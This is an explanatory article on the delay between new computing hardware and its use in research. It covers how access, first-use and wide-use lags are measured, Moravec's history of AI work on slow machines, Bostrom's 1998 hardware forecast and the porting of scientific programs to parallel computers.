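# The delay between new computing capacity and its use in research

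## What the lag is and how it is measured

New supercomputers and new kinds of chip are often in service for years before most of the research that could benefit from them uses them. Researchers first have to get access, and they seldom own the first machine of a given speed. Programs written for older chips may also run slowly on the new ones, or not at all, until somebody rewrites them. Physicists and climate scientists have dealt with this delay for decades. AI developers now face a version of it each time they open a data centre, and its length affects how soon spending on hardware produces results.

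### Machines, speeds and programs

Compute is the amount of calculation a machine can do, or the amount a piece of work used. The common unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. The size of a calculation is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a machine in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it does per second. A petaflop/s is 10^15 FLOP/s and an exaflop/s is 10^18. Older machines are rated in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, which counts instructions of every kind and does not convert to FLOP/s at a fixed rate. MIPS appears mostly in histories of AI, and AI researchers worked for a long time with about 1 MIPS.

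A speed in FLOP/s means little without the precision of the numbers used. Scientific simulations commonly use 64-bit numbers, which hold about sixteen significant digits. Training an AI model requires far fewer digits. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a study of some 500 machines, reports that developers mostly used 32-bit numbers until the 2010s, moved to 16-bit in the late 2010s and now seem to be moving to 8-bit. Chips work much faster on shorter numbers, so a machine's speed depends on the precision, and so can its ranking against another machine.

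A supercomputer is a large group of computers joined by a fast network to work on one problem. Many now rely on accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs that do many simple calculations at once and need programs written for them. Porting means rewriting a program to run well on a different kind of machine. It can involve splitting one long sequence of steps into thousands that run at the same time, and rearranging the data so that it reaches the chips without delay. For *Considering Time in Designing Large-Scale Systems for Scientific Computing*, Chen, Poon and colleagues (2016) interviewed scientists, engineers and staff around a US government computing centre. They found that scientists often turned to the engineers and staff for help with porting. As early as 2005, the National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* described hardware,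 software, algorithms and people as one ecosystem, in which a change of architecture is disruptive and expensive.

AI work divides into training, in which a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers using a very large body of data, and inference, in which the finished model answers requests. The two make different demands on a chip. Pilz and colleagues note that Nvidia's H20 matches the company's H100 on some inference work, despite having a seventh of the H100's raw calculating speed, because it moves data in and out of memory quickly. Software also affects how useful a chip is. Pilz and colleagues cite an assessment by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that AMD's MI300X was less useful than the H100 for large-scale training, though its specifications were faster.

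The best-known record of machine speeds is the TOP500, a list published twice a year since 1993. It ranks machines by their speed on Linpack, a test in which the machine solves a very large set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, led the November 2026 edition at 2.198 exaflop/s (TOP500, 2026). Of the 500 machines, 291 had accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). That count shows what computing centres bought, but not how many of their users' programs can run on those accelerators, which is harder to determine.

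### From announcement to ordinary use

A new chip comes into ordinary use in several steps, each with its own date. The maker announces the chip and delivers the first ones some months later. An owner assembles enough of them into a machine and puts it into service. Later, one program runs across most of that machine and produces a result. Its authors publish the result or, if it is an AI model, the company releases it. Perhaps much later, most of the people in the field who could use such hardware are using it well.

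Four intervals between dates of this kind matter here, and writers on the subject often run them together.

| Lag | The clock starts when | The clock stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Construction time | the owner decides to build the machine | the machine works |
| Access lag | a given capacity first exists anywhere | the researchers in question can use that capacity |
| First-use lag | the machine enters service | somebody obtains the first result or AI model made with most of it |
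| Wide-use lag | the machine or chip enters service | most of the relevant work uses it effectively |

These lags cannot be added together to get a total. The first-use lag is part of the wide-use lag, and the access lag can continue while the owner of the fastest machine is already getting results from it. The access lag also differs between a national laboratory, a university group and an AI company. None of the lags is measured from the announcement of a machine, although press coverage usually starts counting there. The US government disclosed the purchase of El Capitan, the fastest American machine on the list, in August 2019, and the machine became operational in November 2024. Those five years were construction time, which no porting work could have shortened, though an outsider would call them delay.

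LineShine shows how hard it can be to measure even the simplest of these intervals. The machine first appeared on the TOP500 in June 2026. *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that by November a calculation run on it, covering 200 million silicon atoms, was part of the work named as a finalist for that year's Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing. The machine could have begun work before it was listed, so the true first-use lag may be a good deal longer than the five months between these dates. The article also does not give the share of the machine that the calculation used, so the result may not meet the definition at all.

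### Dating events

The most direct way to measure a lag is to subtract the earlier date from the later one. This works for single machines and for chips, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware and models, has used dates this way to estimate the working lives of AI chips. Averages over many cases are less reliable because the cases with both dates are not a representative sample.

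Programs that nobody manages to port have no completion date, so they drop out of the average. Recent machines cause a related error. Suppose five programs take 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8 years to run well on a new machine, an average of 4 years. After three years, an observer finds three finished programs, with an average of 2 years. The more recent the machine, the shorter its lag seems, so a plain average can show porting speeding up when nothing has changed. A median that counts the unfinished programs as "longer than three years" avoids this error. In the example the median is 3 years, and the observer can calculate it as soon as the third program is finished. The median can also include programs that are never finished, provided somebody listed them from the start.

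Publication adds time to the end of the measured lag, because a scientific paper appears months or more after the calculation it describes, and a company may hold back a finished model for testing. Pilz and colleagues partly corrected for this by subtracting the length of the training run from the publication date to estimate when training began. Their method does not remove the interval between the end of training and the release, so their estimated start dates will tend to be too late.

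Errors in the start date can instead make the measured lag too short. In most cases, Pilz and colleagues had to use the date a machine was first reported as the date it began operating, and they expect most of these dates to be a few weeks to a few months late. A three-month error hardly matters for a five-year lag, but it would halve a six-month lag, and lags that short are plausible for AI companies, which have strong reasons to use new chips immediately.

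Secrecy is the larger problem with companies. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Coverage varies by company, from about 43% of Meta's chips to under 4% of Google's TPUs and none of Apple's. The researchers could match about half of the largest known training runs to a machine, and found official confirmation of the match for only a third. Any estimate of the first-use lag for AI therefore rests on a minority of cases, mostly ones that a company chose to publicise.

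Another difficulty is that the first-use lag ends with a result made on "most of" a machine, and some owners may never use a machine that way. A company can divide a data centre among many experiments, several smaller training runs and inference for customers, and keep every chip busy. Measuring the lag by dating events would then show a lag that never ends, even though no capacity was idle.

### Comparing growth curves

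When dates are missing, a lag can still be measured from the speeds of machines. The lag is the number of years since the world's largest machine had the same speed as the machine a field uses today. A plot of the largest machine's speed over time shows the year when it had that speed.

If the largest machine grows by a constant factor g each year, its speed at time t is C(t) = C(0) × g^t. Let the field's machine be slower by a factor k, so that it runs at C(t)/k. The lag L is the number of years since the largest machine ran at that speed:

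C(t − L) = C(t)/k

Dividing both sides by C(t) leaves g^(−L) = 1/k, and taking logarithms gives

L = log(k) / log(g)

with logarithms to any base. With k = 10 and a doubling every 18 months, g is 2^(12/18), or 1.59, and the lag is 5.0 years. If the largest machine grows by 2.5x a year, the same tenfold gap is worth only 2.5 years. A field can therefore be "ten times behind" in two periods and have waited twice as long in one of them.

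The economists Diego Comin, Bart Hobijn and Emilie Rovito compared countries in the same way, calculating how many years earlier the United States had used each of ten technologies as intensively as other countries did. The Schumpeter's Century blog post *Technology Lags* (2009) reprints their paper's abstract.

The result depends mostly on the growth rate chosen for g. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of leading AI supercomputers, measured at 16-bit precision, grew by 2.5x a year between 2019 and early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.4 to 2.7. More chips per machine and faster chips contributed about equally, at 1.6x a year each. For the top machine on the TOP500, they cite an earlier estimate of 1.45x a year from 1994 to 2023. That looks low, since the first petaflop/s machine entered operation in 2008 and the first listed exaflop/s machine arrived in 2022, a thousandfold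 rise in fourteen years, or 1.64x a year. Growth has slowed sharply since then, with the top machine's speed rising from 1.102 exaflop/s in June 2022 to 2.198 in June 2026.

| Growth of the largest machine | Factor per year | Lag when k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the TOP500, 2022 to 2026 | 1.19 | 13.3 years |
| Top of the TOP500, 1994 to 2023, as cited by Pilz and colleagues | 1.45 | 6.2 years |
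| Doubling every 18 months | 1.59 | 5.0 years |
| Top of the TOP500, 2008 to 2022, from milestones | 1.64 | 4.7 years |
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019 to 2025 | 2.5 | 2.5 years |

The 13.3 years in the top row overstates the lag because the formula assumes steady growth throughout, and growth here was not steady. The first listed machine to exceed a tenth of LineShine's speed was Japan's Fugaku, which took first place in 2020, so a field that now works at a tenth of LineShine's speed is about six years behind. Where a record of the largest machines exists, it is safer to take the date from it and use the formula only when nothing but a trend is known.

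Even the 2.5x figure needs some care, because it comes from a line fitted through the 57 machines that ranked in the world's top ten when they first became operational. Comparing only the leaders at each end of the period gives a slower rate. xAI's Colossus, which led in March 2025, was a little over 50 times as fast as Summit, the US government machine that led at the start of 2019. That is growth of about 1.9x a year, and at that rate a tenfold gap equals a lag of 3.6 years. The two results differ because a few machines built in 2017 and 2018 were far above the later trend. Pilz and colleagues could not tell whether these remained the largest until 2021 or whether their search had missed bigger ones.

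Errors in k affect the lag less, because the lag depends on the logarithm of k. Doubling k adds one doubling time to the lag, or 18 months in the slower case above and nine months in the faster one.

The method gives an access lag directly when k compares machines that two groups can use. El Capitan, the largest known public machine in the data of Pilz and colleagues, had 22% of the speed of Colossus, so k was about 4.5. Leading company machines grew by a factor g of 2.7 a year, which puts the public sector about a year and a half behind in early 2025. Public machines grew by a factor h of only 1.9 a year, so the lag lengthens every year by 1 − log(h)/log(g), or about four months. Most academics were further behind, because El Capitan exists mainly for nuclear weapons work.

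Pilz and colleagues provide another real value of k, this time for the use of machines rather than access to them. They assumed that chips reach 40% of their rated speed in training, so they estimated the speed that each of the largest training runs required by dividing its compute by its duration and then by 0.4. A run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP over 100 days would need a machine rated at about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. From 2019 to 2025, the largest company machines were about ten times as fast as the largest runs required. Measured at the fastest precision each machine offers, the speed of company machines grew by 3.0x a year, so machines fast enough for the largest runs had first existed about 2.1 years earlier.

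Those two years cannot be read as time lost to unready software, because the largest machine and the largest run in a given year may belong to different companies. The calculation also leaves out the experiments before a final run, which can occupy a large part of a machine. The curve method measures only how far apart two quantities are in time, so it cannot distinguish a field that uses small machines because its problems are small from one that cannot get access to large machines.

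Both curves also rely on Linpack speeds, which can overstate how fast a machine runs research code. The National Research Council noted that Linpack represents programs with modest needs for traffic to memory and between processors, while many other codes reach only a small fraction of a machine's peak speed. A companion test, HPCG, is closer to real scientific code because it puts more strain on memory and communication, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU only supercomputer*. LineShine reached about 80% of its theoretical peak on Linpack, according to IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026), but its HPCG speed was 22.0 petaflop/s, 1% of its Linpack speed, in the results of TOP500 (2026).

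If Linpack overstated every machine's speed by the same factor, the error would cancel out of k. The error nearly cancels for LineShine and El Capitan, which both reach about 1% of their Linpack speed on HPCG, but Fugaku, which has no accelerators, reaches 3.6%. El Capitan is 4.1 times as fast as Fugaku on Linpack, which amounts to three years at a doubling every 18 months, but only 1.09 times as fast on HPCG, or about two months. For scientists whose programs resemble HPCG, El Capitan therefore added very little capacity that they could be late in using.

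Linpack speeds can distort estimates of the lag for AI training because the test uses a different numerical precision. El Capitan is 18% slower than LineShine on Linpack, but on a mixed-precision version of the test, which is closer to the arithmetic of AI training, it reaches 16.7 exaflop/s and LineShine reaches 7.9. Calculating the lag for AI training from Linpack speeds would therefore rank the two machines in the wrong order.

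The list is also incomplete. The Next Platform (2025), a trade publication, noted that Chinese national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois do not submit results. Companies have little reason to submit, since the test takes machines and engineers away from paying work. An unlisted machine makes a given speed seem to have appeared later than it did, so everyone else's access lag is measured as too short. The November 2026 list had only 27 new machines, the fewest ever, in a year of record spending on AI hardware.

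### Counting machine hours

Computing centres' records could show how much of a field's everyday work has moved to new hardware, which dates and speeds do not. At the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center in California, which Chen and colleagues studied, hundreds of projects share the machines, and research groups apply each year for a stated amount of machine time. If the centre also records which programs use the accelerators, it can calculate what share of all hours ported programs use each year. The wide-use lag is then the time until that share passes some threshold, such as half.

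This measure comes closest to the definition of wide use, but the result depends on whether one counts hours or projects. If the five largest of 100 projects consume 60% of the hours, and only those five have ported their programs, then use is already wide when counted by hours but only 5% when counted by projects. Large groups can more easily pay for programmers, so counting by hours will usually give a shorter lag.

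The share also depends on which machines are in the denominator. If a centre admits only ported programs to its new machine, the share on that machine is 100% from the first day, while the groups it turned away keep working on older machines elsewhere. The count therefore has to cover all the machines the field uses, which few centres can do alone. Logs may also record a program that runs a tenth of its work on an accelerator in the same way as one that keeps the chip fully occupied, so measuring "effective use" requires data on speed as well as hours.

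### Fitting diffusion models

Economists who study the spread of technology face similar gaps in their records, and some estimate the missing dates from the shape of later growth. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) gives the best-known estimate. It covered 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries, and found that countries adopted a technology on average 45 years after its invention.

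They did not look the dates up. In their model a technology consists of a stream of improving versions, and a country that adopts late has few versions in use at first. Each new one then adds a lot. As the stock of versions grows, each further one adds less, so the country's use of the technology rises steeply after adoption and then flattens. The equation they fitted, as set out in Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, an earlier draft, is

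m = b1 + y + b2·t + b3·[(μ − 1)·ln(t − T) − (1 − α)·(y − l)] + error

Here m is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use, such as the tonnage of steamships; y is the logarithm of national output; y − l is the logarithm of output per head; and t is the year. The constants μ and α describe price mark-ups and the share of capital in production, and the economists set them at 1.3 and 0.3 from other evidence. The unknown to be estimated is T, the year of adoption, which appears only in ln(t − T). The slope of that term is 1/(t − T), so it is ten times as steep five years after adoption as it is fifty years after. A curve that is still flattening quickly therefore suggests recent adoption.

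The overall level of use goes into b1, which differs by country, so a poor country does not count as a late adopter merely because it has few ships. Comin and Hobijn estimated b2 and b3 from American data, which they trusted most, and applied those values to every other country. For steam and motor ships, the estimated adoption dates were 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. Measured from the first American steamboat patent in 1788, the lags range from 25 to 171 years.

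The lags vary widely. In the draft, the mean was 47 years, the median 35 and the standard deviation 39. Half of the countries had adopted personal computers and the internet in under 15 years. Technologies invented a decade later spread 4.3 years faster on average. Later work with similar models gives similar means of 42 years for 25 technologies in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) and 41 years for 31 technologies in *How do new technologies diffuse*.

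In a little under a third of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology, the draft's method implausibly placed adoption more than ten years before the invention, so Comin and Hobijn excluded those cases. Some of the data were too noisy to show a bend in the adoption curve. Other data began so long after adoption that the curve was already flat, and in some African countries decolonisation or civil war had bent it in the wrong direction.

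The 45-year figure does not carry over to supercomputers, because it averages across whole countries, many of them poor, and technologies as old as the railway. It also counts from invention, whereas the wide-use lag counts from the day a machine enters service. The distinction between when a group starts to use a technology and how intensively it uses it afterwards does carry over. Many studies of diffusion record only the share of potential users who have started, which tends to follow an S-shaped, or logistic, curve. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that this pattern does not hold once intensity is also counted. A logistic curve may therefore fit the number of ported programs well and still give a poor forecast of the hours those programs will run.

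AI chips also change too fast for the method. Comin and Hobijn used only series with more than ten yearly observations. In Pilz and colleagues' data, Nvidia's V100 made up over 90% of installed performance between 2019 and 2021, its successor the A100 was the most common chip by 2023, and the H100 had passed half of the total by July 2024. A chip that leads for two or three years provides only two or three yearly observations, which almost any type of curve could fit.

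## AI research on slow computers, 1960 to 2008

The computers most AI researchers used hardly became any faster between 1960 and 1990, as Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, documented. In 1997 the philosopher Nick Bostrom forecast when AI laboratories would have hardware comparable to the human brain. Both described a long delay before AI researchers got access to new computing capacity.

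### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, while the power available to AI programs stayed near 1 MIPS. The price of the machine did change over that period. The prices below come from Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, a summary of a chapter of his book *Robot*, and the speeds before 1990 come from the first source.

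| Period | Price of a typical AI machine | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | $10 million | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | $1 million | just under 1 MIPS (PDP-10) |
| Early 1980s | $100,000 | 1 MIPS (VAX) |
| Late 1980s | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS (Sun-3 workstation) |
| 1990s | a few thousand dollars | 10 MIPS in 1993, 30 in 1995, over 100 in 1997 (personal computers) |

The price of the computers that AI researchers used in the mid-1960s is uncertain. According to the summary, they used the supercomputers of the day, but according to the article, they had already lost access to those and worked on medium-sized machines costing a few million dollars. In either case, the price of the machines they used had fallen at least a hundredfold by the late 1980s.

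Moravec's explanation is that falling budgets and a growing number of machines absorbed the gains. In symbols,

P = e × B / N

where P is the speed of one machine, e is the speed that a dollar buys, B is what the field spends on computers and N is the number of machines it buys. P stays level if spending per machine, B/N, falls as fast as e rises.

In the 1970s the main change was in B. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 had brought AI generous defence funding, but this declined sharply as the Vietnam War ended. Laboratories kept their PDP-10s for almost the whole decade, and Stanford's laboratory got a 1.5 MIPS successor only because the manufacturer donated it. Funding improved somewhat in the early 1980s, but more research groups shared it, and soon individual researchers had their own workstations. Moravec gives no figures for B or N, so his account does not show how much each contributed.

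The rise in N also brought a benefit that the series leaves out. Many people shared each PDP-10, and a program that got a tenth of the machine's time ran at about 0.1 MIPS. A researcher who moved from that to a 1 MIPS workstation had ten times as much computing power, but Moravec's graph would show no change. Progress in the 1980s was probably better than the flat line suggests.

By 1990 a low-end personal computer provided 1 MIPS for $1,000, and there was little reason to buy anything cheaper. Machine prices stopped falling, so hardware improvements went into speed. According to Moravec's *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), individual AI and robotics programs had 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998, and research robots had 1,000 by 2000, a doubling about every year.

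The curve method measures a field's lag by finding when the largest machine had the same speed as the field's machines. If a field's speed does not grow, its lag lengthens by a year every year. AI researchers had roughly the speed of a leading machine in 1960 and still had that speed in 1990, so by then they were about thirty years behind. The lag later shortened, but it was still at least eight years in 1998, when they had 500 MIPS, half the speed that Moravec gives for supercomputers in 1990.

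### How Moravec measured speed

For recent machines Moravec converted the results of standard speed tests into MIPS, and he reported that the tests usually agreed to within a factor of two. Few such tests exist for older machines. There he used a formula, which Nordhaus (2002), in *The Progress of Computing*, sets out as

power = 0.05 × [6 + log2(memory) + word length] / [(7 × add time + multiply time) / 8]

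The numerator measures how much information one operation handles, and the denominator is the average time per operation in a program that does seven additions for every multiplication. The scale sets a VAX 11/780 at 1 MIPS. Halving the addition and multiplication times doubles the result, but memory affects it only through the logarithm of its size. A thousandfold increase in memory adds 10 to a numerator of around 60, which raises the result by about a sixth.

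Memory mattered much more to vision researchers than the formula implies. Moravec himself recalled that a single image could fill the memory of a 1 MIPS computer. The formula would therefore leave out much of the benefit of replacing one 1 MIPS machine with another that had more memory.

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, started his own history of computing from Moravec's data. He found little documentation and some errors, and set about checking all of the data against original sources. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) says an advantage of the formula is that it needs only facts available for virtually every computer since 1940. However, the formula leaves out many operations of modern computers and all the advantages of better software. Anders Sandberg, commenting on the article in the journal's published exchange, thought that comparisons in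 MIPS between very different machines were probably accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

Errors of that size would not change the main finding. If the AI machines of 1990 were really three or even ten times as fast as those of 1960, they would still have missed nearly all of a hundred-thousandfold improvement. The choice of machines to represent AI is a more serious problem.

### Fast machines that went unused

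Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whether the series showed the median AI researcher's computer or the fastest one that any AI researcher could use. He pointed out that some researchers had used Connection Machines, computers with thousands of small processors, before 1990. If progress depends on the fastest machine, a flat median is weak evidence about progress.

A handful of AI laboratories received CM-2 Connection Machines, each with 4,096 processors, but used them very little. In 1992 Moravec tried half a dozen ways of fitting his robot-mapping program onto one. The program had to align two grids of data repeatedly, and the slow links between processors limited it to about 40 MIPS. His desktop workstation provided 20 MIPS, so two workstations would have done the same job more cheaply.

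The main obstacle to using the CM-2 was porting programs to it, rather than getting access. It worked well for problems that fitted its grid of processors, but other programs had to be rewritten and might still gain almost nothing. Similarly, Moravec said that the special-purpose vision computers robotics groups built for themselves always needed about five years before their hardware and compilers were usable, and by then a general-purpose computer offered the same power for less money. An AI laboratory's fastest machine could therefore be rated at much more than 1 MIPS without speeding up much research.

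Some researchers saw no need for more speed, although Moravec (1976) had estimated in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* that a PDP-10 was far too slow to match human vision. By his estimate, the visual system performs 10,000 simple operations a second, each across a million-point image. A PDP-10 took 160 seconds to perform one, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He reduced the gap to a factor of 100,000 after allowing for operations that a program could skip.

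John McCarthy, a founder of the field and Moravec's adviser at Stanford, disagreed. McCarthy (1976), in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, doubted that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the power. He thought that the computers of the time could reach it if programmed well enough, though he allowed that the shortest path might include Moravec's increase in speed. Moravec's estimates implied that the newer KL-10 computer should fully process a large picture in 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours, so McCarthy argued that if brute force could solve vision, a patient researcher could already demonstrate it.

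That is a good objection to the claim that slow machines made a solution impossible, but a weaker one to the claim that they slowed the search for it. A researcher who needs a thousand attempts at nine hours each will occupy the computer for a year. Moravec had argued in 1976 that more power would let researchers compare methods by experiment instead of working everything out in advance.

How much slow computers held back AI as a whole is harder to determine. Hanson noted that many researchers chose problems where they thought the obstacle was a program's lack of knowledge, and avoided vision and speech because those needed fast computers. In their view, a thirty-year lag in speed may have done little harm. Moravec thought they had made a giant mistake, because most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous computing power as well as knowledge. He conceded that other bottlenecks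 would appear if a few researchers suddenly received vastly faster machines.

### The chess exception

Chess programs ran on much better hardware than the rest of AI. A winning program brought its sponsor free advertising worth millions of dollars, and from 1960 onwards IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel supported computer chess. Moravec names oil exploration and intelligence gathering as less visible exceptions, where results were valuable enough to justify the expense of the largest computers.

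On Moravec's graph, the rating of the best chess program rises from about 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Over the same period, the number of move sequences that the machines could explore grew by a factor of ten million. Programmers also contributed a few good ideas, libraries of openings and endings, and careful tuning, so the graph does not isolate the effect of speed.

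Deep Blue's place on the AI graph also overstates its general-purpose computing power. Moravec rated the machine at 3 million MIPS because it examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine one. But 256 chips that could only process chess moves did most of that work, and the general-purpose part of Deep Blue provided only about 1,000 MIPS. The full rating is some 30,000 times what a personal computer offered in 1997, but a vision researcher could have used only the general-purpose part, which provided about ten times as much as a personal computer.

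Sponsors also gave up less than it seemed when they lent supercomputers to chess programmers. In his reply to Hanson, Moravec explained that the Control Data and Cray machines used for chess were undergoing tests before delivery to weapons laboratories. Chess programmers borrowed them when nobody else could use them. Prestige was enough to get the programmers this temporary access, but not a supercomputer of their own. The exception supports Moravec's view that money and priorities kept AI on slow machines, since AI programs did run on the fastest computers once an owner had a reason to allow it.

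### Why supercomputers went to other work

By 1998 the largest supercomputers were approaching Moravec's estimate of the human brain's computing power. He started from the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second. The supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS.

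Hans Moravec did not expect anyone to use supercomputers for AI. A machine costing tens of millions of dollars could run physical simulations that had no cheaper substitute, while millions of people could already do the work of one artificial human. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense only when their computers cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

The argument assumes that a supercomputer would produce one artificial worker. Elsewhere in the article, Moravec observes that people can copy a trained program. He suggests that a large computer at the factory could do the training and many cheaper machines could then run the result. Spreading the large computer's cost over every copy could make $20 million a reasonable price long before a $1,000 machine was fast enough. Moravec applies this reasoning to manufacturing robots but not to the question of who would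 buy a supercomputer for AI.

David Villa, another commentator, asked why nobody would spend $20 million just to prove that human-level AI was possible. Moravec replied that the project would need hundreds of millions, and that too few people thought it would pay off. He was also content to wait, because extra money buys a fixed multiple of speed while hardware keeps improving anyway. If speed per dollar doubles every year, spending a hundred times more per researcher puts that researcher only 6.6 years ahead (log(100)/log(2)).

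In a simple model of Moravec's, a thousand researchers each have a workstation that starts at 100 MIPS and doubles in speed every year, reaching 100 million MIPS in year 20. If funders instead keep ten researchers and give each a machine costing a hundred times as much, the machines reach that speed in year 14. But the ten would have to make all the discoveries that the thousand would have made in twenty years, and Moravec did not think they could. Hanson objected that the model lacked the crucial part, a rule for how the rate of discovery depends on both people and computing power.

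### Bostrom's forecast

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used both Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, 10^14 operations a second, and a higher one of his own. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal to get 2.5 × 10^17, which he gives as 10^17 operations a second. His estimate applies if a computer has to simulate every neuron individually, and Moravec's applies if it can imitate groups of about a thousand neurons efficiently.

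The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 did 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. Reaching 10^14 takes 6.1 doublings, which would happen by 2004 if speed doubled every 12 months, or by 2007 if it doubled every 18. Reaching 10^17 takes 16 doublings, which would happen by 2014 or 2022 at the same rates. Bostrom's published ranges are slightly later, at 2004 to 2008 for 10^14 and 2015 to 2024 for 10^17.

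Bostrom stressed that these dates were for the world's best experimental supercomputers, and that AI researchers might wait up to another decade, depending on funding, for machines of the same speed. He did not calculate this access lag. Moravec's figures would have implied a longer one. The best machine of 1997 was about 15,000 times as fast as a 100 MIPS personal computer, a gap that would take about 14 years to close if speeds doubled every 12 months and 21 years if they doubled every 18 months. But Bostrom was thinking of leading AI laboratories, which could expect faster machines than a personal computer.

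### How the forecast turned out

The forecast for 10^14 operations a second was right. In a postscript dated October 2005, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14. Speeds had doubled about every 13 months since his first calculation, close to the faster of his two assumptions. In an August 2000 postscript, he had relayed IBM's expectation of a machine above 10^15 by around 2005, but the first one entered operation in 2008.

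Supercomputers also reached the higher speed, 10^17 flop/s, within his range of dates. If speeds grew steadily between the first petaflop/s machine in 2008 and the first listed exaflop/s machine in 2022, they passed 10^17 in about 2017. Fugaku was well above that speed when it took first place in 2020.

It is harder to date when researchers gained access to new computing capacity. In 2004, AI researchers still had far less computing power than the fastest machines offered, according to *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004). Several supercomputers could by then do more than 10^13 operations a second, but none was available for robotics, and a company building self-navigating vehicles worked with about 10^9 on board. Moravec also notes that Virginia Tech had joined 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine capable of just over 10^13 operations a second for only about $6 million.

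At that price, 10^14 operations per second would have cost about $60 million in 2004. If the cost halved every 12 to 18 months, it fell to $1 million between 2010 and 2013, which a well-funded laboratory could afford. Neural-network researchers were moving to GPUs in those years, which probably lowered their costs faster. AI groups therefore very likely had this capacity within ten years of Blue Gene/L, as Bostrom expected, although this is an estimate of when they could afford it, not when they first used it.

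Data from Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading company machines reached 10^17 operations a second in roughly mid-2018. El Capitan reached 16.7 exaflop/s on the mixed-precision test, and xAI's Colossus was about 4.5 times as fast in March 2025, so Colossus could do at least 7.5 × 10^19 operations a second. The mid-2018 date comes from counting back from Colossus at 2.7x a year, the rate at which leading company machines grew. This extends a trend that starts in 2019, and Colossus may not lie exactly on it, so the date could easily be off by a year or two.

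These are lower-precision operations, while the supercomputer dates above are for 64-bit arithmetic. El Capitan is about nine times as fast on the mixed-precision test as on Linpack. If we divide the speed of the company machines by nine, they reach 10^17 a little over two years later, in late 2020. The access lag behind the supercomputers of about 2017 is then three to four years, instead of the one year calculated from the raw figures.

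| Speed | Bostrom's range for supercomputers | First supercomputer | AI laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 2004 to 2008 | by October 2005 | about 2010 to 2013, from cost |
| 10^17 | 2015 to 2024 | about 2017, by interpolation | about 2018 at low precision, about 2020 at 64-bit |

Low precision is enough for some purposes. Bostrom's higher estimate assumes 5-bit signals, so a computer imitating them would gain little from 64-bit numbers.

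The brain estimates are much less certain than these dates. Bostrom's 2005 postscript describes Blue Brain, a project to simulate a small piece of the cortex in great detail. Simulating a whole brain that way would take about 2 × 10^19 operations a second, 200 times his higher estimate. It was also uncertain when the software would follow the hardware. In March 2008 he wrote that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%, and that no major breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred.

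Moravec's ten-year limit on the wait for access held for 10^14 and was too cautious for 10^17. He had allowed for a shorter wait if funding agencies came to appreciate AI's potential, but most of the money came from companies, and by 2025 public laboratories were the ones that had to wait. He had raised the possibility of company funding with Hanson in March 1998, when he wrote that Microsoft or some other firm might decide to give its researchers far more computing power.

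## Rewriting scientific programs for parallel machines and GPUs, 1990 to 2018

Physicists, chemists and climate scientists had access to fast computers while AI researchers were still waiting for it, but their existing programs often gained little from a new supercomputer. Twice between 1990 and 2018, supercomputer designs changed so much that scientists had to rewrite their programs to benefit. First, machines made of many separate processors replaced vector computers, and later computing centres added GPUs.

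### From vector computers to GPUs

A vector computer applies one instruction to whole lists of numbers, for example to add two columns of figures. Scientists could write ordinary loops in Fortran and rely on a compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, to find the loops that suited the hardware. Good compilers took a long time to develop. According to the National Research Council, Cray delivered the first Cray-1 in 1976 with no compiler and an extremely primitive operating system. Twenty years later, Cray's vector machines had good compilers and hundreds of commercial programs.

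Meanwhile, manufacturers had begun building machines with many processors, each with its own memory. One processor cannot read another's memory directly, so the program has to send data in messages. A weather model, for example, can give each processor one piece of the map, but after every time step each processor must send the values along the edges of its piece to the processors handling the neighbouring pieces. Compilers were poor at deciding how to divide the map, what to send and when, and the Council described them as still in their infancy more than 20 years after parallel computers came into use.

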